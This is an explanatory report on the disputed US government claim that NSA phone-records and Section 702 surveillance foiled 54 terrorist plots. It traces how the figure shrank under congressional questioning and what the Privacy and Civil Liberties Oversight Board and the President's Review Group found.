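# Disputed Claims of Terrorist Plots Foiled by Surveillance Programs

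## The programs, and what it means to say one foiled a plot

In June 2013 US officials defended two surveillance programs of the National Security Agency (NSA) by saying that they had helped to prevent more than 50 terrorist plots. The press had exposed both programs days earlier, starting on June 5 with the first of a series of *Guardian* articles based on classified documents leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. The government then confirmed that one program collected the phone records of most Americans and the other collected the emails and calls of foreigners abroad. Officials later put the number of cases at 54, and the claim about foiled plots became a main argument for keeping both programs. But the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a US agency whose members can read classified files, found no case in which the phone program had directly helped to disrupt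 an attack, though it judged the other program much more favorably.

### A record of nearly every call

The phone program dates from October 2001, when President George W. Bush authorized the NSA to collect call records in bulk without going to a court. In May 2006 the government moved it under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (the FISA court), whose judges hear intelligence applications in secret. The name "Section 215 program" comes from its new legal basis, Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which covers FBI requests for business records relevant to an investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. PCLOB's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) gives a detailed public account of how the program worked.

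About every ninety days, the court issued new orders requiring phone companies to send the NSA, every day, records of the calls on their networks. These records, known as metadata, included the two phone numbers and the date, time and duration of each call, but not what the callers said. The NSA kept the records for five years, and no one ever looked at the vast majority of them.

Analysts had to begin each search from a "seed", usually a phone number. One of 22 designated NSA officials first had to find a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that the number was associated with a terrorist organization listed in the court's orders. For example, it would be enough if one intelligence report linked a man's emails to a known terrorism suspect and another supplied a number he was thought to use. The approval lasted a year, or six months if the number's user was probably an American.

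The software worked outward from the seed, a technique the NSA calls contact chaining. The first "hop" took in every number in direct contact with the seed, the second every number in contact with those, and the third every number in contact with the second group. PCLOB calculated that if each number has 75 new contacts, two hops give the analyst the complete calling records of 5,625 numbers, and a third brings in records involving more than 420,000. The NSA used slightly fewer than 300 seeds in 2012. Late that year the court also let the agency run the searches automatically and pool the results. By PCLOB's arithmetic, that pool would have held records involving over 120 million numbers, and analysts could search it without showing any suspicion.

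When a chain turned up something of interest, the NSA wrote a report and sent it to the FBI or another agency. If the report contained information about an American, one of five senior officials first had to decide that the information was related to counterterrorism and that readers needed it to understand the rest. Between May 2006 and May 2009, the NSA sent 277 reports containing about 2,900 phone numbers and similar identifiers. Each identifier was only a lead. The FBI still had to find out whose it was and whether that person had done anything, so the program could not have stopped a plot by itself.

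The best argument for collecting everyone's phone records, rather than asking companies for a suspect's, is that investigators can see the second hop, meaning the contacts of a suspect's contacts. Suppose suspect A calls B, whom investigators don't know, and nothing about the calls looks odd. An investigator who must request records one number at a time has no grounds to request B's, and so never learns that B also calls C, a number of high interest. If B's records are already in the database, the investigator can see the link between A and C. Bulk collection was also supposed to be faster and to provide five years of history, when a phone company might have had only a year and a half. These capabilities are real, but whether they ever changed the outcome of a case is a separate, empirical question.

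### Chosen foreigners, and what they write

Section 702, which Congress added to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008, lets US agencies target foreigners abroad and collect their communications from US companies without individual warrants. According to PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2014), the attorney general and the director of national intelligence certify once a year which categories of foreign intelligence they want, including international terrorism. The FISA court reviews the certification and the rules for choosing targets and handling the communications collected, but it does not approve individual targets.

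NSA analysts choose the targets. They must reasonably believe that a target is a foreigner outside the United States, and the target must be likely to communicate a certified type of intelligence. The analyst documents the reasons, and senior analysts approve the decision. The government then sends the target's email address or phone number to a US company, which must hand over the communications, including their content. Officials from the Justice Department and the intelligence director's office review each targeting decision afterwards.

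The surveillance is large in scale even though it is targeted. The NSA had 89,138 targets in 2013, and by 2011 the government was already acquiring more than 250 million internet communications a year. A target doesn't have to be a suspect and may only have information about one. When an American writes to a target, the government also gets the American's message.

In the 2021 essay *Data Collection*, Dempsey, who served on the Board from 2012 to 2017, compares how intrusive the two programs are. Section 702 goes deeper because it collects content, but it covers only particular accounts, whereas the phone program by definition swept up people whom nobody suspected of anything. The programs also differ in what an investigator could learn from them about a plot. An intercepted email may contain a question about explosives from a person no one has heard of, while a call record shows only a connection,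 and someone must already suspect one of the parties. Officials nevertheless defended both programs in June 2013 with a single total, and in Dempsey's view they conflated the success of one with that of the other.

Congress let Section 702 lapse at the end of June 12, 2026 (Michigan Public, 2026), but collection did not stop then, because the FISA court authorizes it a year at a time. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, lawmakers and congressional aides have said that the court last approved it in March 2026.

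### Four questions

The claim that a program foiled a plot combines several claims, and in a given case some can be true and others false. It helps to ask of each case whether there was a plot, whether it was stopped, whether it would have been stopped without the program, and who checked these claims.

The intelligence agencies' own list counted cases in which a program "contributed to a success story", which did not have to involve a planned attack. It could be a prosecution for material support, the crime of giving money, goods or services to a terrorist group. It could also be negative reporting, where analysts use the records to show that a foreign suspect or plot has no contacts in the United States. This helps an investigator who is short of time, but there is no American plot to foil. Counting plots can also undervalue a program. In *How to Measure the Value of NSA Programs?*, Waxman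 (2013), a law professor who had worked at the Pentagon and the National Security Council, pointed out that much counterterrorism work aims to break up a group's recruiting and funding well before anyone plans a specific attack. When that work succeeds, there is no plot to count. He thought the number of foiled plots was a poor basis for policy, whichever side cited it.

The fact that an attack did not succeed is weak evidence that anybody prevented it, because plotters can lose interest or build bombs that do not work. The attempts to bring down an airliner on Christmas Day and to set off a car bomb in Times Square both failed, although PCLOB noted that the phone program gave no advance notice of either.

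Most of the dispute is about whether the program made the difference. Participants have used at least three standards to judge this, often without saying which. A contribution is any use of a program's information in a case, whether or not it changed the outcome. A unique contribution is information that investigators did not also get another way. Under the stricter but-for test, a program foiled a plot only if the plot would have gone ahead without the program.

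The last two, unique contribution and the but-for test, are easy to confuse. A reviewer can check for a unique contribution by looking in the case file for the same fact from another source, but the but-for test requires judging what would have happened without the information. Unique information may have made no difference to the arrest. It may also be unique only because investigators stopped looking once they had it. Timing matters too, since information that duplicates another source but arrives a week early can be more useful than unique information that arrives late.

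Whether a program foiled a plot also depends heavily on what the government could have used instead. When PCLOB discussed the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway, it wrote that without a tip from Section 702 monitoring the plot "might have succeeded", which is about as strong a claim as one can usually make about what would have happened without a program. It then asked whether the government could have monitored the same foreigner under an ordinary court order. The Board acknowledged that this would be possible in some such cases, but said the government could follow fewer people and might miss important messages while the application went through.

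The Board and Waxman agreed that the test is hard to meet and gave much the same reason, that intelligence work is cumulative and agencies are supposed to combine their sources. Waxman added that a long list of plots foiled by one program alone might be a bad sign, because it would suggest that agencies were working in dangerous isolation from each other. The Board accepted that a program can be worth having even if it never supplies the single decisive clue, but not that "some value" is enough for a program that affects nearly every American. It wanted to know whether less intrusive means could have produced comparable results, and whether any unique value outweighed the harm to privacy. The Board's chairman, Medine (2014), in *Statement of David Medine*, put the burden of proof on the executive branch, as the commission on the September 11 attacks had done ten years earlier.

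### Three sources and one plot

These standards can give very different results. Suppose an informant, a wiretap and a phone-records program each have an independent 0.8 probability of detecting a given plot, and detection is enough to stop it. The probability that all three miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, so the probability that at least one detects it is 0.992. With only two of the sources, the probability of detection is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96. Removing one source therefore lowers the probability of stopping the plot by 0.032.

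Across 1,000 such plots, the authorities would stop 992. Each source would turn up in about 800 of the files, and the people who run it could truthfully claim to have helped foil each of those plots. The three sets of claims would add up to 2,400 successes from 1,000 plots. Yet if Congress abolished one source, only 32 more plots would go ahead, the ones that only that source would have caught.

The small number can also mislead. The separate losses for the three sources add up to 96, but abolishing all three at once would lose 992. Each source can therefore have a low but-for score even if the system as a whole contributes a great deal, which is Waxman's objection. The objection has less force when the decision is about one program and the others stay in place. Congress faced that kind of decision over phone records, so 32 is the relevant figure there.

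The example assumes that the sources are independent, which real sources seldom are. If all three would catch exactly the same plots, removing one does not change the chance of catching a plot. If one source catches plots that the others miss, removing it can lower that chance by as much as 0.2 on these numbers. Removing a sole source lowers it by the full 0.8, twenty-five times the loss in the independent case. A source whose tip prompts the use of all the others is in nearly the same position, because without the tip nobody would have been looking. A monitored email account can plausibly provide such a tip, but a call record that points to a man whom the FBI is already following cannot.

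### Who checked

Outsiders can seldom answer any of this because the files are secret, so it matters who has read them. In *Plots, murders, and money*, Cayford, Pieters and Hijzen (2018) examined the public documents of American and British intelligence overseers from 2006 to 2016 and found that these bodies hardly ever tested whether a surveillance program worked, leaving that to the agencies. The exceptions were the Board's two reports and one Defense Department audit, which followed a complaint to a fraud hotline. The courts whose rulings the study covered took effectiveness for granted. Cayford, Pieters and Hijzen themselves use the contribution standard, the easiest of the three to meet, which counts a technology as effective if one can observe it contributing toward a security goal.

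The Board grew out of a 2004 recommendation by the September 11 commission. A 2007 law made it an independent agency within the executive branch. The president appoints its five members, no more than three of them from one party, and the Senate confirms them. The Board reviews the executive branch's actions against terrorism, weighing the need for them against privacy and civil liberties, and ensures that officials consider those liberties when they make law and policy. It can advise and recommend but cannot shut a program down. For more than four years it had no members. Medine took office as chairman on May 29, 2013, a week before the first Snowden article, and thirteen senators soon asked the Board to look into both programs. Members and staff received classified briefings from the NSA, the FBI and the CIA, read classified court opinions and inspector general reports, and watched a demonstration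 of the phone program at the NSA.

The intelligence agencies themselves compiled the list of successes. Dempsey recalls that the Board asked them for every instance in which the phone records had proved useful. The agencies also checked a draft of the Board's analysis of the phone program's effectiveness for factual errors. Because they had every reason to submit their strongest cases, a poor result on that list is stronger evidence against the program's effectiveness than a good result would be for it.

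PCLOB lost all but one of its members in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). In April 2026, with Section 702 up for renewal, its staff issued a new, largely favorable report on the program. Civil liberties groups questioned whether a board with one member could still count as an independent check.

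## The official count of 54 and how it shrank

The official count dates from a House Intelligence Committee hearing on June 18, 2013, less than two weeks after the first *Guardian* article. General Keith Alexander, the director of the NSA, testified that the two programs had supplied "critical leads to help prevent over 50 potential terrorist events" in more than 20 countries. His statement was hedged, since a lead may not result in an arrest, "help prevent" allows that other agencies and sources contributed, and a "potential terrorist event," which Alexander did not define, need not be a plot.

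The transcript *House Select Intelligence Committee Holds Hearing on Disclosure of National Security Agency* (2013) also shows how officials made the list. The FBI, the CIA and other agencies were still reviewing the cases, and the National Counterterrorism Center was checking the details. Alexander would only put the number at "50X", in case another agency objected to one of the cases. He said colleagues were instead telling the NSA about three or four it had missed, which it was adding. Because the agencies collected only successes, nobody could calculate a success rate from the list.

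Jim Himes, a Democrat from Connecticut, told Alexander that it was not enough to say the programs had "contributed", and asked how many of the 50 episodes would have occurred without the phone program. Alexander replied that just over 10 had a domestic link and that phone records had contributed to the vast majority of those. He did not say how many would have occurred without the program. When Himes pressed, Sean Joyce, the FBI's deputy director, called it "an almost impossible question". Yet Joyce had answered the same question about Section 702 earlier in the hearing, when he agreed that without it the FBI would not have identified Najibullah Zazi, who planned to bomb the New York subway.

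President Obama was less certain about Zazi. "We might have caught him some other way," he had said in a television interview the day before, quoted in *NSA director defends surveillance, says Wall Street plot foiled* by the Associated Press reporter Dozier. Obama argued that the programs increased the chances of preventing such an attack "at the margins". That claim is easier to defend than any count of foiled plots, because it does not require knowing how a particular case would have turned out.

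The public radio station WRVO (2013) reported that the government had named four cases by the end of the hearing. One of them, the San Diego case, was plainly not a plot. When a congressman asked Joyce to repeat what the man in San Diego had been planning, Joyce answered that the man had been giving money to a terrorist group overseas.

The NSA sent several congressional committees a list of 54 cases on June 21. In *Remarks by GEN Keith Alexander*, delivered in Baltimore on June 27, Alexander (2013) said that 42 of the cases involved disrupted plots and the other 12 involved material support for terrorism. He said 50 had led to arrests or detentions. Twenty-five of the cases occurred in Europe, 11 in Asia and five in Africa, while 13 had a US nexus, meaning a link to the United States such as a suspect or target there. According to Alexander, Section 702 had played a role in 53 of the 54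 cases, and the phone program had contributed to 12 of the 13 with a US nexus.

### From "contributed" to "thwarted"

The qualifications began to disappear on the first day. Reporting on the June 18 hearing, Dozier wrote that Alexander said the programs "foiled some 50 terrorist plots worldwide". The Pentagon's news service made a similar claim in the headline of *NSA Chief* (Simeone, 2013), that surveillance had stopped more than 50 terror plots.

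Obama also dropped the words "help" and "potential". *Remarks by President Obama and German Chancellor Merkel in Joint Press Conference*, the White House transcript of his June 19 appearance in Berlin, records him describing both programs and then citing "at least 50 threats that have been averted because of this information". He concluded that "lives have been saved". By saying "because of", he made a claim about what would have happened without the programs. The Associated Press account by Kuhnhenn (2013) changed "averted" to "thwarted".

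Alexander described the 54 cases in several ways within a single speech in Baltimore. He first said that the programs had "contributed to our understanding" in 54 cases and "in many cases" had helped to enable the disruption of plots. On that wording, some of the 54 involved no disruption. A few minutes later he said "Fifty-four terrorist activities disrupted", and then "We have defended the nation 54 times", although 41 of the cases were in Europe, Asia and Africa. The Pentagon news service used the careful version this time, in DVIDS's *Leaks Damage National Security, NSA Director Says*.

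In October 2013 the investigative news organization ProPublica (2013) traced the claim through speeches, letters and congressional statements. It found that NSA officials had mostly used some form of "contributed to", the wording in a chart the agency declassified in July. But at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas at the end of that month, Alexander showed a slide that read "54 ATTACKS THWARTED". A letter to NSA staff, signed by Alexander and his deputy, credited the agency with having contributed to keeping the country and its allies safe from "54 terrorist plots". ProPublica got the letter from a reporter who had obtained it, and the NSA did not respond when asked to authenticate it.

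Members of Congress went further. Republicans and Democrats on the House Intelligence Committee both put up web pages headed "54 Attacks in 20 Countries Thwarted By NSA Collection". The committee's chairman, Mike Rogers, told the House that the programs had "stopped and thwarted terrorist attacks" 54 times. The CBS interviewer Bob Schieffer raised the number to 56 on air.

Some members also changed which program the number referred to and where the attacks would have taken place. After the House narrowly defeated an amendment to end the phone program, Joe Heck, a Republican from Nevada, said in a statement about the amendment that Section 215 had "thwarted 54 terrorist plots against the US (and counting)". James Lankford, a Republican from Oklahoma, spoke of 54 plots "here in the United States" when answering a question about phone records at a town hall meeting. The NSA's own breakdown supported,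 at most, the claim that phone records had contributed to 12 cases with a US nexus, and at least one of those was not a plot. The error mattered because these were arguments about whether to keep the phone program.

Members' offices said they had relied on the NSA. A spokeswoman for Lynn Westmoreland, a Georgia Republican who had spoken of 54 foiled plots, told ProPublica that he was citing declassified information directly from the agency. Justin Elliott, the ProPublica reporter, thought the NSA could have foreseen this. He told WNYC Studios that a cynic would expect the media to shorten a carefully worded sentence of 35 or 40 words to "Fifty-four attacks thwarted by NSA surveillance". He thought reporters could quote the president or the NSA director, but should ask for evidence and, if none came, add that the NSA had not substantiated the claim.

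In December 2013, a federal judge, Richard Leon, cited ProPublica's article in a ruling that the phone program was probably unconstitutional. The count of 54 was still part of the debate in January 2014, when TIME's *Usefulness of NSA Mass Surveillance ‘Overblown’* called it the officials' standard defense and reported that a think tank's review of terrorism cases had found it misleading.

### Leahy's questions

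Patrick Leahy, the Vermont Democrat who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, had read the classified list. At a hearing on July 31, 2013, he said that it was evidence of Section 702's value but did not show "dozens or even several terrorist plots" that the phone program had helped prevent (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Strengthening Privacy Rights and National Security*, 2014). He also complained that supporters of the phone program kept conflating its results with those of Section 702, and he did not think this was a coincidence.

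John Inglis, the NSA's deputy director, first called all 54 cases plots. He then gave the smaller numbers, 13 and 12, and said the but-for test was hard to apply because the agencies used their tools together. He said only one of the 13 came "close to a 'but for' example" and named Basaaly Moalin, the San Diego man who had sent money to al-Shabaab, a militant group in Somalia. When Leahy asked whether it was safe to say there were not 54 such cases, Inglis agreed.

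Joyce then defended the phone program. He compared the government's tools to a baseball team, which has a most valuable player but also needs players who hit singles every day. He said that in the subway case, the program had given the FBI a phone number for one of Zazi's associates that it did not already have. Leahy asked whether the FBI had already known about the man, and Joyce said it had.

Alexander missed that hearing because he was at Black Hat, where his speech reduced the count further. In *Keynote Address by General Keith Alexander*, Alexander (2013) said that searches of phone records had provided leads in eight of the 12 cases involving them, but had produced nothing of operational value to the FBI in the other four. The official total had included those four cases.

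Leahy questioned Alexander in person on October 2, in an exchange recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Continued Oversight of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act* (2018). Leahy said of the 54 cases, "These were not all plots and they were not all thwarted." Asked to answer yes or no, Alexander agreed that they were not all plots and that only 13 had some connection to the United States. Leahy then said Inglis had found only one example of terrorist activity that the authorities would not have stopped without the phone records, and asked whether Inglis was right. "He was right," Alexander answered. "I believe he said two."

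Inglis had named one, and the second was probably the subway case, which Joyce raised immediately afterwards without claiming that the phone records were decisive. emptywheel's *The Scandal of Lying about “Thwarted” “Plots” Started 4 Years Ago*, a blog post critical of the program, compared the two hearings and pointed out that Congress had heard about Zazi before. In 2009 Senator Dianne Feinstein cited his arrest when arguing against a proposal to limit Section 215 orders to records with some tie to a suspect.

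Press accounts of the October hearing also left out some qualifications. The Washington Times (2013) reported that Alexander had admitted the database had foiled "only one or perhaps two" plots, far fewer than the 54 the administration had claimed. But the 54 had always covered both programs, and the one case Inglis named was not a plot.

### What the smaller numbers count

| Number | What it counts | Official source |
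|---|---|---|
| 54 | Cases to which at least one of the two programs contributed | Alexander, June 27 |
| 42 | Cases that officials called disrupted plots | Alexander, June 27 |
| 13 | Cases with a US nexus | Alexander, June 27 |
| 12 | Cases with a US nexus to which the phone program contributed | Alexander, June 27 |
| 8 | Cases in which the phone program gave the FBI leads | Alexander, July 31 |
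| 1 or 2 | Cases that the authorities would not have stopped without the phone program | Alexander, before the Senate Judiciary Committee, October 2 |

The 13 cases with a US nexus are not a subset of the 42 plots in the table, because they include both plots and material support. The published totals do not show how many there were of each. At least one of the 13 must be a plot, because the whole list has only 12 material-support cases, and at most 12 can be, because Moalin's material-support case is among them. His case also means that the last row is not a subset of the 42 plots. If it was the only case to come close to passing the but-for test, then no plot on the list did.

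The number 12 also refers to two different groups. Twelve cases concerned material support and 12 involved phone records, with at least one case in both groups. Inglis also testified that phone records had contributed to a plot that was disrupted overseas. He may have meant one of the 12 phone-records cases, because a plot can have a US nexus and still be disrupted abroad.

All 54 cases involved at least one of the two programs. Section 702 played a role in 53 and the phone program in 12, so 11 cases involved both. Another 42 involved Section 702 alone (by coincidence, also the number of plots), and one involved phone records alone. The phone program therefore added only one case to the total, though in the other 11 phone records may have supplied something that the intercepted messages did not.

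### The officials' case

The phone program held records of calls within, to and from the United States, so Alexander argued that it was unfair to judge it against plots in Europe or Asia. He said the right comparison was 12 of 13 domestic cases, or 92 percent, rather than 12 of all 54, or 22 percent. He was right that the overseas cases should not count against the program, but 92 percent is not a success rate either. The list included only cases to which one of the programs had contributed, so it omits domestic plots that the authorities uncovered without either program and those that nobody uncovered.

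The case for Section 702 was much stronger. Alexander told the House in June that he believed it had been critical in half of the cases, and at Black Hat he said it had provided the initial tip in roughly half. An initial tip is the kind of contribution most likely to pass the but-for test. Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, leading critics of the phone program, accepted that Section 702 was useful but argued that phone records had "played little or no role in most of these disruptions", according to the Daily Herald's *Surveillance prevented 54 terror cases, NSA says*.

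Outsiders could check very little of this. Alexander said that describing the cases in detail would help terrorists work around the programs, and that the congressional committees would see every case. The public learned about only four, and ProPublica found reasons to doubt the official account of each. Its doubts included whether the surveillance had been necessary and whether there had been a serious plot. Chancellor Merkel offered some support in Berlin, saying that American information had helped Germany against the Sauerland Group, Islamist extremists who had planned attacks on US troops and citizens there in 2007, but she did not say which program had produced the information.

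Lawmakers with access to the classified list disagreed about it. Leahy read it and found the case for the phone program unconvincing. Jim Langevin, a Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, told constituents that the programs had been "directly effective in thwarting and derailing 54 terrorist attacks". His spokeswoman said he had relied on information that the NSA gave the committee. The committee's own spokeswoman defended counting the material-support cases, saying the programs had put terrorists in jail before they could plot further. That benefit is plausible, but claiming it requires guessing what each prisoner would have gone on to do.

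### "Peace of mind"

At the October hearing, James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said it was unfortunate that people judged the phone program only by plots foiled, and allowed that officials might be partly to blame. He suggested a "peace of mind metric", which would give the program credit for ruling threats out. After the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013, the agencies had used the phone program to check for a further plot against New York. That summer, when a threat from al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen led the United States to close several diplomatic posts in the Middle East, intelligence collected overseas pointed to a number of American contacts. Analysts checked each one and found no connection to a domestic plot.

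Clapper was describing negative reporting, which can save investigators time. Senators who wanted to end the program still had reason to be suspicious, because he offered this measure just as the count of foiled plots was falling sharply. The emptywheel post objected that each such check could include tens of thousands of innocent people.

The measure itself is also flawed, because the program can hardly fail it. A search that finds a suspicious contact produces a lead, and one that finds nothing produces peace of mind. Judging whether that reassurance is worth anything would require knowing how often a real accomplice would have shown up in the phone records, and whether the FBI could have got the same answer by requesting the records of the numbers it was worried about. Clapper's two examples address neither point. Alexander acknowledged at the same hearing that the NSA and the FBI needed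 to do better at tracking the results of the leads the NSA passed on.

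## What the oversight board found in the twelve phone-records cases

Twelve of the 54 cases on the agencies' list involved phone records. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program*, published on January 23, 2014, is the main public analysis of those twelve. The Board found that the FBI could have learned almost all of the same information without bulk collection, and three of its five members recommended ending the program. The two dissenters objected less to the Board's account of the cases than to using past cases to judge the program.

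### How the Board examined the cases

For each case, the Board tried to establish what the phone records had accomplished and whether investigators could have got a similar result by requesting the records of particular people. Members and staff read classified material on the program and asked the agencies follow-up questions. They also spoke with companies that had received the court's orders and heard serving officials explain the value of both programs at a public hearing in November 2013.

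The agencies checked the Board's draft analysis for errors and omissions but did not see its conclusions or recommendations. Officials then reviewed the report for classified information, and the Board said this did not change its analysis. The White House received a near-final draft on January 3, but the Board said nobody outside it had reviewed the substance. The Board's account of the cases is fairly trustworthy because the agencies knew the files and had a strong motive to object if the Board had overlooked a success.

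Until Medine arrived, the Board had no staff and only four part-time members, who could each give it about a day a week. All five members testified in February 2014 at a hearing published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *The Report of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2015). Patricia Wald, a former federal appeals judge, said there that the agencies had never refused to tell the members anything, but that the members had to know what to ask. This makes it harder to find abuses than successes, which the agencies had every reason to volunteer.

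At the same hearing, Senator Sheldon Whitehouse called the phone program probably the most overseen in the history of American intelligence and doubted that one more overseer would make much difference. Medine replied that in ten years of oversight nobody had paid adequate attention to the program's legal foundation or effectiveness.

To judge whether bulk collection was necessary, the board had to consider what else investigators could have used. The FBI can demand phone records with a national security letter, which needs no court approval, and prosecutors can subpoena them. Either way, officials must name the numbers they want and send a separate request to each company, which may take days or longer to respond. The records normally show only a suspect's direct contacts.

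In practice the gap was sometimes narrower. The FBI had asked at least one company for a suspect's "community of interest", which went beyond direct contacts. From 2003 to 2008, phone company employees worked inside an FBI unit and looked up records there. Going through the FISA court could be slow, however. Senator Dianne Feinstein cited Alexander's testimony that it took nine days on average in 2009.

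### Seven kinds of value

The Board sorted the cases by the kind of help that the phone records had given.

| Kind of value | Cases | What the Board found |
|---|---|---|
| Negative reporting | 5 | The records helped to rule out a US link to a foreign suspect or plot |
| Adding or confirming details | 7 | In nearly every case the FBI obtained the same information by other means |
| Triaging | 4 | The FBI got phone numbers quickly in an urgent investigation, but they did not help to disrupt an attack |
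| Identifying an unknown suspect | 1 | The suspect had sent money abroad, and the FBI might have found him anyway |
| Discovering that a known suspect is in the United States | 0 | Possible in theory |
| Identifying a plot | 0 | No known instance of a direct contribution |
| Disrupting a plot | 0 | No known instance of a direct contribution |

The counts add up to 17 because some cases belong to more than one category, and the Board did not claim "scientific precision" for the categories. Triaging, for example, is much like adding details, except that the information comes fast enough to help investigators decide which leads to follow first.

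Besides the five cases of negative reporting, the twelve included four that officials had already described in public: the New York subway plot, an early plan to bomb the New York Stock Exchange, David Headley's plot against a Danish newspaper, and Moalin's payments to al-Shabaab. The Board did not name the other three, in which the phone records only repeated or corroborated what the FBI had found by other means. The Board had examined all twelve cases and called Moalin's "perhaps the strongest success story" that the program had produced, which suggests that the government was not keeping better examples secret.

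### The main finding and its limits

The Board wrote that it had "not identified a single instance involving a threat to the United States" in which the phone program "made a concrete difference in the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation". It also knew of no instance in which the program had directly helped to discover an unknown plot or disrupt an attack. In seven years the program had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, Moalin, who was not planning an attack.

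The statement about outcomes covers only threats to the United States. The statement about plots also applies overseas, but it rules out only direct contributions. Both statements could therefore be true even if the phone records indirectly helped stop a plot overseas, and Inglis had testified that they contributed in some way to one overseas case.

By the standards participants in the debate used, the phone records contributed to all twelve cases and made a unique contribution in a few. They did not pass the but-for test in any case that involved a threat to the United States. Even where the records produced new information, the Board saw little sign that investigators could not have got it with a targeted request.

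The Board looked separately at the three advantages claimed for bulk collection (speed, five years of history and the second hop) and found no concrete result in the classified material that depended on any of them. It did accept that the second hop can help analysts set priorities as well as find hidden links. Suppose a suspect often calls three people, and two of them always call each other at about the same time as one of them talks to him. Only the second hop shows the calls between those two, which give an analyst a reason to look at them first.

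The board also questioned whether negative reporting could justify the routine collection of everyone's phone records. Soon after its report, the press reported that the NSA was collecting only about 30 percent of call records. Medine told the Senate Judiciary Committee that he could not discuss the figure in public, but that it would not change his view of the recommendations. If the figure was right, negative reporting was much less useful than officials had suggested, because a suspect's calls with American contacts could be among the records the NSA did not have.

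### The President's Review Group

A panel appointed by President Obama had reached a similar conclusion six weeks earlier in *Liberty and Security in a Changing World*, dated December 12, 2013. The five members of the panel, called the President's Review Group on Intelligence and Communications Technologies, were Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism official; Michael Morell, who had recently retired as deputy director of the CIA; and three law professors, Geoffrey Stone, Cass Sunstein and Peter Swire.

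Leahy read out the Review Group's main findings in January 2014 at the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Hearing on the Report of the President's Review Group* (2015). The group concluded that the information from the phone program was "not essential to preventing attacks", and that the government could readily have obtained it in time with conventional Section 215 orders. The group also found that the NSA could not confidently name any case that would have ended differently without the program. This last finding is a little weaker than the Board's, because it concerns what the NSA could claim.

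Senator Chuck Grassley, the committee's senior Republican, doubted that the group had looked closely enough. He understood that it had spent only one day at the NSA, and he pointed out that none of its members had supervised terrorism investigations at the Justice Department or the FBI. But Morell and Clarke had long experience using intelligence against terrorists, and the Board reached much the same conclusion after a longer study.

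The group recommended only that the government stop holding the phone data itself. Phone companies or another private body would keep it, and the government would need a court order for each search except in an emergency. The press, though, took the group's report as a call to shut the program down. *President Obama's Own Experts Recommend End to NSA Phone Data Spying* (Ross, 2013) quoted Clarke as saying that there was "no real need for the government to store data" about people's calls.

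Morell tried to correct the impression in a *Washington Post* article on December 27, arguing that a program can be important even if it has not been essential so far. He added that if this one had existed before September 2001, "it would likely have prevented 9/11". The Center for Security Policy, a think tank, concluded that he had contradicted his own panel, but strictly speaking he had not, because the panel was assessing the program's record and the September 11 attacks came before the program began. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked the other panel members to raise their hands if they agreed with Morell about September 11, they did not, and Sunstein explained that they had not investigated the question.

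All five nevertheless told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the government should still be able to search phone records. Stone acknowledged that the program's value was "not demonstrable from specific cases" and said it lay in the possibility that the program would one day allow the government to prevent a major attack it could not otherwise prevent. Morell said the program "only has to be successful once to be invaluable". He also said that Section 702 had proved "much, much more valuable" against terrorism.

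On the day Morell's article appeared, federal judge William Pauley upheld the phone program and wrote that its effectiveness "cannot be seriously disputed". He relied on officials' congressional testimony and their declarations to his court about the subway, Stock Exchange and Headley cases. Less than a month later, the Board reported that in these three cases the phone records had largely repeated what the FBI already knew. Pauley's opinion is therefore weak evidence that the program was effective, since it started from the government's account of the cases and the Board had tested that account.

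### Brand and Cook on how to judge value

Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, both former Justice Department officials under President George W. Bush, dissented from the recommendation to end the program, but neither argued that phone records had changed the outcome of any of the twelve cases.

Brand objected to judging a preventive program by whether it had already been the key factor in stopping an unknown plot. She thought the records' main benefit was that they were immediately available if needed. In a crisis, analysts could search several companies' past records at once to find connections or drop useless leads, which "could be critical in thwarting the plot". At the February hearing, she also gave an example of how negative reporting might help, saying that if the government can establish that a plot abroad has no domestic side, it may not have to ground every airplane in the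 United States.

The intrusion on privacy seemed small to her, because the database held phone numbers without names and analysts looked at only a tiny fraction of them. She feared that the public would condemn the agencies for intruding on privacy when a program leaked, then blame them for failing to prevent the next attack. But she did not want the program to continue indefinitely without checks, so she proposed formal reviews at regular intervals, with the Board taking part, to see whether newer investigative tools had made it less useful.

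Cook accepted more of the majority's case. She agreed that the government had so far failed to show that the program, as designed, justified its potential risks to privacy, and she wanted to modify it. But she thought the majority had treated preventing a specific attack as the most important, and possibly the only, measure of the program's value. She would also have given the program credit for helping investigators decide whom to pursue, understand a terrorist group, confirm intelligence from other sources or rule out a threat.

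This criticism is only partly fair. The Board's seven categories cover most of what Cook listed, and the majority counted the cases in each. But the majority doubted that such help was worth much when the FBI already had the same information or could have requested it. Cook's better argument used this reasoning against the majority. She asked how much difference the program made to privacy if other tools could do essentially everything it did. The majority did not answer her directly, but its recommendation implies that targeted requests leave most people's records alone.

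### Burglar alarms and fire insurance

Some officials gave the Board a simpler version of Brand's argument. They compared the program to a burglar alarm or a fire insurance policy, which is worth having even if there has never been a break-in or a fire. In the Senate, Morell also compared it to homeowners' insurance.

This argument has some merit, because a few years without a success are only weak evidence against a program meant for rare events. Suppose the phone program would stop one major attack every twenty years on average. If such successes occur at random, the probability of seeing none in seven years is e^(−7/20), or about 0.70. A very valuable program could therefore have the same record that this one had in 2014.

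The majority replied that there had been attempted attacks in those years, and that the program had given no advance warning of the subway plot, the Christmas Day airliner bombing or the Times Square car bombing. The lack of warning matters because there were plots to detect. If the program had a 50% chance of detecting each attempt, the probability of missing all three would be 0.5³, or 0.125. With a 20% chance, it would be 0.8³, or about 0.51. The three misses are therefore decent evidence against the program being reliable, but not against it working occasionally.

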